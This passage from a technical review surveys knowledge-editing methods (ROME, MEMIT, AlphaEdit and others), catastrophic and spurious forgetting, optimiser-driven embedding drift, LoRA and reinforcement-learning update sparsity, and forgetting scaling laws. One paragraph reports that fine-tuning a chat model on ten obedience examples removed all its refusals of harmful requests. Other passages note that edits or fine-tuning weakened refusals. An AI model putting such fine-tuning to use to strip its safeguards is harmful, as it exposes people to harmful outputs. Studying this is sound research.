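The memorisation score tests only whether the model repeats the keyword after the keyword's own text. A person who learns that a country has a new president also knows that the answer to "Where was the president born?" has changed. Cohen, Biran and colleagues named such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and built a benchmark of them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six tests. The examples below assume an invented edit that makes Ann Hale the mother of the novelist Tom Reed.

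| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Ann Hale's children include Tom Reed |
| Compositionality I | Tom Reed's mother was born where Ann Hale was born |
| Compositionality II | The mother of the author of Reed's novel is Ann Hale |
| Subject aliasing | The answer is the same for "Thomas J. Reed" |
| Preservation | Ann Hale's other children are still her children |
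| Relation specificity | Tom Reed's own birthplace has not changed |

Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to carry an edit through to related facts. The methods did worst on the two compositionality tests, which need two steps of reasoning. *RIPPLECOT* reports that in later tests with three and four steps, performance fell as the number of steps increased.

A model may fail to give a new fact when the prompt is worded differently. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited a model to answer "Harvard" when asked which college the musician Herb Pomeroy attended. When given the beginning of a sentence about his college instead, the model completed it with "Oxford". The model failed in this way on about 70% of the facts they had successfully edited in question form.

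Newer models do somewhat better on the consequences of a new fact. In the single-edit tests of *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), the editing method ROME raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on consequences from 7 to 17 out of 100, but lowered its score on unrelated facts from 57 to 23.

If a change spreads by gradient overlap rather than by logic, one would expect both priming and missing ripple effects, even though they look like opposite failures. "Vermilion" and the colour of sand share a theme and a sentence pattern, whereas a president's name and birthplace may share much less. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines this idea by comparing the success of ripple effects with the similarity of the facts' gradients.

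The term "ripple effect" can mislead because papers use it in different senses. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it for an unwanted change to other facts, which a good editing method should eliminate. Cohen and colleagues use it mostly for a change that a good method should bring about.

### Writing a fact into the weights

Most of these tests used direct edits instead of ordinary training. The best-known methods, ROME (rank-one model editing) and MEMIT (mass-editing memory in a transformer), treat part of the network as a memory that stores values under keys. In each layer, a weight matrix W receives a pattern of activity k, which represents the subject and the relation in question, and returns another pattern, v = W·k, which carries the answer. An edit with ROME has four steps:

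1. Find the layer that matters. The editor disturbs the network's internal activity and restores it piece by piece, to see which layers bring the correct answer back.
2. Compute the key. The editor runs the subject through the model and records the pattern k₁ that reaches W.
3. Choose the value. With the weights frozen, the editor searches for an output v₁ that would make the model give the new answer.
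4. Change W so that k₁ now returns v₁.

The smallest change that achieves the last step is

Δ = (v₁ − W·k₁) · k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ·k₁)

In a simplified version of ROME's formula, the values of other facts shift in proportion to their keys' overlap with k₁, as answers do in a linear model. The full formula also accounts for how often the model uses each direction among its keys.

MEMIT inserts many facts at once and divides the change among several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give its formula for a series of edits:

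Δ = R·K₁ᵀ · (K_p·K_pᵀ + K₁·K₁ᵀ + K₀·K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − W·K₁

K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, K_p the keys of earlier edits, and K₀ the keys of old knowledge that the edit should preserve. Since nobody can list all the knowledge in a model, editors usually estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The formula trades some error on the old facts for a better fit to the new ones, and if the old and new keys overlap, it cannot fit both exactly.

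### Single edits that break a model

A single edit can occasionally damage a model's general language ability as well as neighbouring facts. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make single edits from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, starting each time from the original model. They tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and counted a value above 1,000 as collapse. By this measure, 77 of the edits collapsed GPT-2-XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama2-7b. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

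The usual checks could miss the damage from an edit. After GPT-2-XL was edited to attribute a product called Motion to Microsoft instead of Apple, it still passed the test on unrelated facts, although its perplexity had reached 6,275 and its answers to questions about everyday physics were close to random guessing.

In the two GPT models, the subject of a dangerous edit was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". In Llama2-7b it was often a name ending in a full stop. Two later papers traced the collapse to the method's implementation. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the implementation mixes keys computed with random text before the subject and keys computed without it, which differ greatly in the collapse cases. Using only keys computed with random text kept the models stable, but they then recalled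 the new fact only if the test prompt also began with such text. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a corrected version made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J without the sudden collapse.

So a fault in one program largely caused the most dramatic result in this literature, in which a single edit destroys a model. The result does not show that any single new fact can do this, but it does show that a broken model can still pass a test on a few unrelated facts.

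### Hundreds of edits in a row

In practice, models are corrected repeatedly over time, and the damage can accumulate. Gupta and colleagues made up to 1,000 edits with ROME and 2,000 with MEMIT, one fact at a time. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its ability at other tasks. Then it abruptly lost nearly everything and could no longer be edited successfully. This sudden loss came after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME, and after about 1,400 with MEMIT on GPT-J.

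With ROME, the model broke because of individual edits that disabled it even when they were made first. These edits moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as ordinary edits did, and the implementation fault probably explains many of them. With MEMIT, the damage must have built up over the series, because the edit at which the model collapsed did no such harm when made first. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layers drift until the rest of the network can no longer use their output.

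The choice of facts in the series also matters. Yang and colleagues applied in sequence 107 edits that had each caused collapse on their own. Nearly every combination of method and model broke down within 60 edits. With 107 ordinary edits, ROME raised Llama2-7b's perplexity only from 37.25 to 37.5, while MEMIT raised it to about 100. Two other methods, one based on fine-tuning and one on a helper network that predicts the weight changes, ruined the model with either set.

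The same group later questioned whether edits work even when they don't break the model. The standard test supplies the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest, and cuts the output off at the correct length, so a model can pass even if it would have begun wrongly or gone on to contradict itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) let edited models freely write answers to questions they had previously got wrong. Single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the roughly 96% usually reported for such methods. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10%. These tests used a corrected version of ROME, so its old fault does not explain the result.

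### Keeping edits away from old facts

AlphaEdit, the method of Fang and colleagues, replaces MEMIT's compromise with a restriction that permits only changes that have no effect on the keys in K₀. This is called projecting the change onto a null space. Suppose that keys have three dimensions, that all old keys lie in the first two, and that the new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An edit that acts only on the third dimension can give the new key any value while leaving the old answers exactly as they were. But the change uses only part of the key, so it has to be 25% larger than an unrestricted one. If the new key were (0.6, 0, 0.1), the change would have to be about six times as large as an unrestricted one, and if the key had no third component, the edit would be impossible.

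In a real model, the old keys extend at least slightly in almost every direction. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the old keys' use of it falls below a chosen cut-off, which makes the protection approximate. The protection also covers only facts that resemble the Wikipedia sample. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the new fact was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the AlphaEdit edits also reduced accuracy on closely related facts that should not have changed, from 89.5% to 67.9%.

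Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these figures and extended the series to 10,000 edits. General abilities held up to about 3,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested favoured the new fact over the old one in only about half the cases, the rate expected by chance. By 10,000, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its handling of requests it should refuse had also worsened.

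Some of their results are hard to interpret. GPT-J returned to 98% after 10,000 edits, but nothing in the method explains how further edits could repair a broken model, so this may be a measurement error. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the method or the published code was the cause. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers are arranged differently, AlphaEdit failed from the start.

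### Longer series and their hidden costs

Developers of newer methods report much longer series. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, blame the collapse on overfitting to each new fact and on the steady growth of the edited weights. By stopping each edit earlier and limiting that growth, they made 10,000 edits without a loss on other tasks. *MEMOIR* (2025) instead writes new facts into an added memory and compares this with other methods after 7,000 edits to Llama 3:

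| Method | Recalls the new fact | Recalls it when rephrased | Leaves unrelated answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GRACE, which also stores its edits outside the original weights, works much like a lookup table. It keeps every edit but rarely applies them to rephrased questions. The comparison benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) found the same weakness. The perfect score in the first column also calls for caution, because Yang and colleagues measured 0.999 for single GRACE edits to Llama 3 under the standard test but 0.036 when the model wrote its answers freely.

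*UltraEdit* (2025) makes the largest claim, reporting stable editing of up to two million facts, but it did not evaluate the edited models' performance at that scale. Edits taken from free text are harder than edits given as subject-and-answer pairs. In tests reported by *ManiEdit* (2026), two rival methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on three language tasks to near zero after 100 free-text edits, and a third did so by 500. ManiEdit kept the model near its original level, but so far the evidence for it comes from its own developers.

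*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail after 2,000 sequential edits, earlier than in Suresh and Hariharan's tests. It also reports that solving for all edits together still works at 10,000, so the number of edits alone does not explain the failure. McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 network showed the same contrast between learning in sequence and learning together.

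Standard scores can also miss the damage from a long series of edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) measures how strongly a model prefers its own remembered answer to a different one in a document it is shown. A useful model holds on to some facts more firmly than others. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautiously tuned LoRA, the MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but the spread of these preferences across unedited facts had shrunk by 36%. Three of the five combinations of model and method tested fell to chance on MMLU, while the standard editing measures still showed perfect edit success and little effect on unrelated facts.

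### Do new facts encourage false answers?

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used ordinary fine-tuning to train a model on questions and answers, varying how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned new facts more slowly than ones that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping early, before the model had learned most of the new facts, prevented much of this increase in errors.

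There are two plausible explanations. Training a model to state things it does not know may teach it to guess in general, or the new facts may interfere with stored ones. The 2026 experiments in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* support the second explanation, at least for facts the model once knew. New facts about random strings did far less damage than new facts about meaningful names, although both were equally unknown to the model. A general habit of guessing should have appeared with both. The habit could still matter for questions the model never knew the answer to, since a measure of forgotten facts would not detect it.

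### How quickly a new fact fades

A model is unlikely to retain a fact that appears only once in a large body of training text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects into the training data of language models as pretraining continued. Each encounter raised the probability of the new facts, but further training on other text gradually reduced the gain. Forgetting followed a power law in the number of training steps, so it was fast at first and then slowed. Models forgot more slowly when trained with larger batches, and faster when their training data contained duplicates.

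On this account, a model retains a fact if the fact reappears before the gain from its last appearance has faded, so that the small gains add up. A fact that appears only once has little lasting effect, which would help explain why models know common facts much better than rare ones. Sun and colleagues' spacing experiments fit this account, since three appearances spaced 160 examples apart were enough for a pattern of priming to emerge. The pattern was still there at the longest interval they tried, one appearance in 400 examples.

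Directly edited facts also fade as more edits are made. In examples from *HiEdit* (2026), rival methods often produced garbled text or the wrong answer after 2,000 to 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, with the worst results on the earliest edits. With HiEdit, which chooses different layers for different facts, the model in these examples still recalled both early and recent edits after 20,000.

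## Where in the network do changes land, and is forgotten behaviour erased?

Comparing a model's weights before and after an update shows where the model changed, but not which changes caused the forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the cause by training the same model on the same new text many times, each time freezing a different group of weights at its old values. If the model forgets less when a group is frozen, changes to that group contribute to the forgetting.

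### Freezing one part at a time

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table of input embeddings, which has one row of numbers per token. The layers in between, here called the body, turn these rows into an internal state h that summarises the text so far. A second table, the output embeddings, also has one row w_t for each token t. The logit of a token is the overlap between its row and the internal state:

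z_t = h · w_t

In the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained existing models on 40 million tokens of Korean without any old data. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. Within each part of the network, they sorted the weights by the typical size of their gradients during training, and then froze one group at a time. These are the results for Pythia-1.4B:

| Frozen weights | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
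|---|---|---|
| Output embeddings, small gradients | 33.7% | +2.0% |
| Input embeddings, small gradients | −1.5% | +0.1% |
| Body, small gradients | −1.3% | +0.3% |
| Body, medium gradients | 20.7% | −5.4% |
| Body, large gradients | 43.8% | −23.8% |

The output weights with small gradients belong mostly to tokens that are rare or absent in the Korean text. In the five models that trained stably, freezing these weights removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting without making the models worse at learning Korean. Freezing an equal number of body weights removed at most 12%, so the effect is unlikely to be explained entirely by the output table having far more weights with such small gradients.

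Much of the forgetting that Han and colleagues measured comes from outside the output embeddings. In four of the five models, freezing one of the body groups prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did, but it also prevented 9% to 41% of the new learning. The output embeddings stand out because freezing them did not reduce new learning. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that forgetting and learning occupy separate parts of the network.

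### Why unseen tokens drift

During training, the gradient of the loss for a token's output row is

(p_t − 1) · h if t is the correct next token, and p_t · h if it is not,

where p_t is the probability the model gave to t. A gradient step therefore pulls the row of the correct token towards h and pushes every other row away from it. If an English word fragment never occurs in the Korean text, training pushes its row away at every position and never pulls it back. Input embeddings behave differently, because a row in that table changes only when its token appears in the text. In the five models with separate input and output tables, 35% to 51% of the input weights received no gradient at all.

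Each push on an unseen token is tiny, because p_t is tiny. With plain gradient descent the row would barely move. But most developers use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Leaving aside weight decay, a separate pull towards zero, the step is

Δθ = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, √v is their typical size, and ε (epsilon) is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, m and √v are equal in size, so they cancel and the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate η, however small the gradient is. Only ε limits this, and its usual value of 10⁻⁸ is too low to have much effect. The following example uses round numbers of realistic size:

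| Steady gradient | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000005 (unseen token) | 0.83 η | 0.0005 η |
| 0.0002 (common token) | 1.00 η | 0.67 η |

The gradient for the unseen token's row is 4,000 times smaller than the gradient for the common token's row, yet at the default ε it produces almost as large a step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ nearly stops updates to the unseen token's row and slows updates to the common token's row by a third.

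### Slowing the drift, and trying to undo it

Han and colleagues made this change to Adam only for the output embeddings. They tested eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The seven with at least 410 million parameters trained stably, and in these the change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without clearly reducing learning. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for instance, loss on old text rose by 0.20 instead of 0.63. The smallest model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate the selection procedure chose for it, and the change did not help.

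The lower end of that range is based on few runs. With three random seeds, the change removed 43.8% of the forgetting in Pythia-410M, but with six seeds it removed 32.7%. Two of the six runs showed little benefit and also learned less Korean.

Editing the output rows after training reversed little of the forgetting. The rows of absent tokens had moved largely in one common direction, which accounted for 66% to 81% of their squared movement. Subtracting part of this shared movement recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and subtracting all of it damaged the new learning. Removing the rest of the movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as bad. Han and colleagues infer that other changes in the same table compensated for the rows' drift and protected old abilities, so an edit that removes only one leaves the other's effect uncorrected. They tried only a few kinds of edit, so a better repair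 may exist.

Since the drift depends on which tokens are missing from the new text, a developer can estimate the risk before training by counting them. Han and colleagues calculated what share of the old text consists of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The share also ranked the three datasets correctly in two other models. However, the learning rate was highest for Korean, which exaggerates the gap between code and Korean. The share predicted drift poorly across models, with a rank correlation of 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance.

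The location of the forgetting changed when the new data used familiar vocabulary. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, freezing the whole output table removed under 3% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models tested. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each position's internal state separately, removed 28% and 40%, but the models learned somewhat less. With a Korean version of the same kind of data, slowing updates to the output rows again removed about 30% or more. The output embeddings are therefore a major site of forgetting only when the new text leaves much of the old vocabulary unused.

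### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO). Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all layers and matrices. When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

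How many weights change seems to depend more on how closely the training text resembles the model's own output than on the type of algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model and filtered for correctness left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point made almost no difference, leaving 69.8% of weights unchanged compared with 68.8% without the penalty.

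But whether a weight counts as "unchanged" depends on how precisely it is stored. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and treated values less than 0.00001 apart as equal. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a gradient at every step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. The format cannot record a change much smaller than 1/256 of a weight, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, the stored value changes only after around 26 steps in the same direction.

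According to Miahi and Belilovsky, a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues found that training entirely in 32-bit precision removes the sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) interprets the sparsity differently, arguing that rounding makes it more visible but that reinforcement learning itself also tends to avoid certain weights. It found that the changed weights overlapped less than chance would predict with the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions. Both effects can operate together, but counting unchanged weights cannot separate them.

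The studies also disagree about which layers change most. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread evenly across the layers, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most occur in the intermediate layers. It also found that the updates to two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal in every layer. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. These two results are compatible because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

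Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities better because it changes fewer weights. The number of changed weights is weak evidence for this on its own, since a few weights can cause most of an unwanted effect. In Sun and colleagues' single-text experiments, restoring the 8% of parameters that had changed most removed nearly all the priming.

### New directions in LoRA

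A LoRA update can alter every entry of a weight matrix, but it limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined these directions with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction, and these directions are called singular vectors. Each part also has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix scales an input along that part's input direction.

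After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions in the updated matrix closely matched those in the original, but after LoRA, some matched none of the original directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these unmatched directions intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the updated matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen cut-off. An intruder can still be a combination of the original singular vectors. In a matrix with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is a combination of all of them, but its cosine similarity to each is only about 1/64, or 0.016.

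To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers shrank the intruders' singular values after training. The models became much better at predicting text similar to their pretraining data, and did only slightly worse on the new task. Shrinking other directions didn't have this effect. Intruders became less common at high rank. LLaMA2-7B had them at ranks up to 256, but a version trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none.

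LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, even when both learned the task equally well, but poor settings could reverse the order. LoRA models also tended to forget more when trained on many tasks in sequence, as intruders accumulated. Han and colleagues suggest that one reason LoRA usually forgets less is that it normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When they let those embeddings train freely alongside LoRA in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, forgetting rose 23-fold.

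These studies mostly measured different things in different settings. Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights after training on text close to the model's own, Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for new directions inside weight matrices, and Han and colleagues measured how much harm each part did when the new text was unfamiliar. The reinforcement learning updates changed few weights but used more than 99% of the available directions, while LoRA changes many weights along few directions.

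The gradient formula suggests that output drift should be smaller in reinforcement learning. If the model samples its own text, each token appears with the probability p_t that the model gives it, so the opposing updates to the token's row cancel on average. Scoring the answers alters this balance, but answers that score below average reverse the direction of the update. Han and colleagues tested only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so this remains a prediction.

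### Forgotten, or only out of reach?

As the early savings tests showed, a wrong answer does not always mean that the information is gone. If it is still in the weights, a different prompt or a little more training may bring it back, whereas erased information has to be taught again.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite several earlier cases of such recovery. One is *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan restored lost capabilities in language models by changing the prompt. Implicit inference is the idea that a model infers from the prompt which task it is being given. Fine-tuning can bias that inference towards the new task and leave the old ability intact. Such a test can prove that an ability has survived, but if every prompt tried fails, another might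 still work.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used retraining to test whether forgotten behaviour is erased. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

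The researchers then trained this model for one epoch on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the facts in the test, so the model could answer only if it had retained them. It scored nearly 100%. At the end of training on the new people, the same procedure recovered 96%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the facts and lost "task alignment", the ability to apply them to the question format.

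In their safety example, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it fully obedient reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the old behaviour had survived, because ten refusals might also be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

Zheng and colleagues traced much of the lost accuracy to the lowest layers, including the input embeddings. Freezing these layers raised final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%. But when Han and colleagues froze the six lowest layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B while training it on Korean, forgetting became slightly worse and learning fell by 11%. Differences in the data may explain the different results. The biographies of new people used the same language and question format as the old ones, while the Korean text left much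 of the old vocabulary unused.

### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts come back without a new prompt or any old data. They pretrained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, the answers in A came from one half of a list and those in B from the other half. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall of A and B declined steadily.

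The collapse comes from the gradient overlap described earlier. Questions about hometowns use similar wording and all the new answers are in one half of the list, so training shifts the internal states for all these questions in the same direction. Suppose that for one person the model learned about earlier, the correct city has a logit of 8, another city in A's half has 5, and a city in B's half has 4. If the shift adds 6 to every city in B's half, that last city's logit rises to 10 and the model answers incorrectly. But the correct city still leads the other city in its own half by 3, so removing the shift restores the correct answer.

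Later training removes part of this shift by itself because a normalisation layer rescales every internal state to a fixed length. A larger shared part of the state therefore leaves a smaller part to distinguish one person from another. This doesn't harm the new facts at first, because the model hasn't learned them yet. Once it has, the shift interferes with them, and training reduces it for old and new facts alike.

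To test this account, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits of the old facts, which completely removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on two kinds of new facts. Recall of old facts fell in both cases. It recovered when the new facts were random pairings of invented people with real places and companies, but not when they linked real products to their manufacturers. The kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never removes it.

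Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts. A single shared direction can evidently hide many facts at once. Persona directions, which change a model's general character, are another example of one direction having broad effects. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

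Palit and colleagues edited the matrices in the body and measured recall of known facts, whereas Han and colleagues edited only the output embeddings and measured the loss on ordinary text. These differences may explain why the first repair succeeded and the second failed. A repair that lets a model recall a fact again does not necessarily restore the exact probabilities of all other tokens.

### Signs of real loss

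Three results would suggest that an update had erased a behaviour: the model fails under every reasonable prompt, retraining on some of the old examples does not restore performance on the others, and the model relearns the behaviour no faster than a similar model learns it for the first time. The last is the savings test, which psychologists used on early networks. Each result can have another explanation, so the evidence is strongest when all three occur together.

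The recovery test of Zheng and colleagues gives a first estimate of how much is erased. By the end of the second task, retraining failed to recover about 4% of the original answers. This is small compared with the apparent loss of about 90%, but the model had trained on only one further task, with 20,000 new people. The test also used a fixed amount of retraining, so it does not show how quickly the model could have relearned those answers.

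Palit and colleagues found that some loss continued after they removed the shared shift. In their account, each old fact also moves separately towards the answers of the new facts that resemble it most. These movements start small but accumulate during training. Unlike the shared shift, they have no common direction that a simple edit could subtract. This slower process caused most of the loss for the facts in B, whose answers came from the same half of the list as the new ones. In the simplified model that Palit and colleagues used to study the mechanism, removing the shared shift barely helped these facts.

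A model can also overwrite what it knows when it runs short of capacity. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that models pretrained nearly to capacity could not learn new information without losing some of the old.

The amount of forgetting a test measures therefore depends on when it is run. Early in an update, a sharp drop in the score may come mostly from hidden facts, and a high learning rate makes this drop deeper. Later, the same score may reflect more permanent damage, because some hidden facts have returned while others have gradually disappeared.

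## How does forgetting grow with the amount of new data?

More new data usually means more training steps, and each step changes parameters that old behaviour depends on. Two studies describe this effect with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training. The older law is based on the number of training steps, while the newer one is based on the number of distinct new tokens and includes the effect of mixing in old data.

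### Forgetting and learning in step

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained the 2023 model Llama 2 7B chat on two datasets, using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. The first dataset, OpenOrca, contained instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second contained news articles published after the model's pretraining. Each run lasted 260 steps and covered at most 4.3 million tokens, with no old data mixed in.

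To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski computed the fine-tuned model's loss on encyclopaedic text, but counted the original model's predictions as the correct answers instead of the actual next tokens. This measure, L_f, is above zero even before the update, because the original model is never fully certain of its own predictions. After the first 50 steps, which the analysis leaves out, forgetting rose almost in a straight line as the loss on the new data, L_new, fell:

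L_f = s − c · L_new

The constants are c = 1.73 and s = 2.05 for OpenOrca, and c = 1.06 and s = 3.13 for the news. Each drop of 0.1 in the loss on OpenOrca therefore added about 0.17 to forgetting. The line accounts for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting with OpenOrca and 97.4% with the news. If the same line held for every kind of training, stopping early would reduce forgetting only by reducing learning.

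A second formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of steps, T:

L_f = u − w · [ (a/P)^α + (b/T)^β ]^ρ

The other symbols are fitted constants. For OpenOrca, u is 0.986, w is 0.00347, a is 388,000, b is 23.6, α is 0.0351, β is 0.147 and ρ is 7.69. The bracket shrinks as P or T grows, so forgetting rises, but by less with each further step. At rank 8, which trains about 20 million parameters, the formula gives 0.82 after 130 steps and 0.87 after 260. At rank 256, with 32 times as many parameters, it gives 0.92 after 260 steps. Doubling the length of training thus adds about as much forgetting as training 32 times as many parameters. (The paper gives 640 million parameters for rank 8, but its own figure for rank 2,500 implies that this number belongs to rank 256.)

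Kalajdzievski also tested both formulas on training methods that were not used to fit them, including full fine-tuning and training only the top three layers. The straight line explained 19% of the variation in these tests, while the formula with P and T explained 87%. The line underestimated forgetting for the top three layers and for IA3, a method that trains only about a million parameters. Two methods that learn the new data equally well can therefore cause different amounts of forgetting, depending on which parameters they change.

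A single forgetting figure also doesn't show which dataset does more damage to each ability. Training on news reduced the model's accuracy on a test of science questions more than training on OpenOrca did, but training on OpenOrca reduced its refusals more. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 24 after training on news and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

### Distinct new tokens and a share of old data

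Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied the amount of new text directly. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 12 domains, among them arXiv papers, legal opinions, company emails, computer code and mathematics exercises. They used between 300,000 and 30 million new tokens and made old data 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mixture, for a total of 1,500 runs. Their law for the loss on old data is

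L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·r) · N)^α + E

L_before and L_after are the losses on old data before and after fine-tuning. D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of model parameters, and r is the share of old data in the mixture. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted separately for each domain. Because B is large, a small r has the same effect in the formula as making the model several times bigger.

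The law describes each model at the point where its loss on unseen text from the new domain was lowest. Past that point the model overfits, meaning it memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting other text of the same kind. A model takes longer to reach this point when it has more new text, so a larger D also means longer training. The exponent β ranges from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for old books, so ten times as much new text multiplies the middle term of the formula by 1.3 to 3.

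For arXiv papers, the published constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. For the model with 334 million parameters and 30 million new tokens, the middle term without old data is

1,523 · 30,000,000^0.30 / 334,000,000^0.74 ≈ 0.131

Adding E gives a rise in loss of 0.191. The same calculation gives the other values:

| New tokens | Rise in old loss, no old data | Rise in old loss, 1% old data |
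|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| 30 million | 0.191 | 0.093 |

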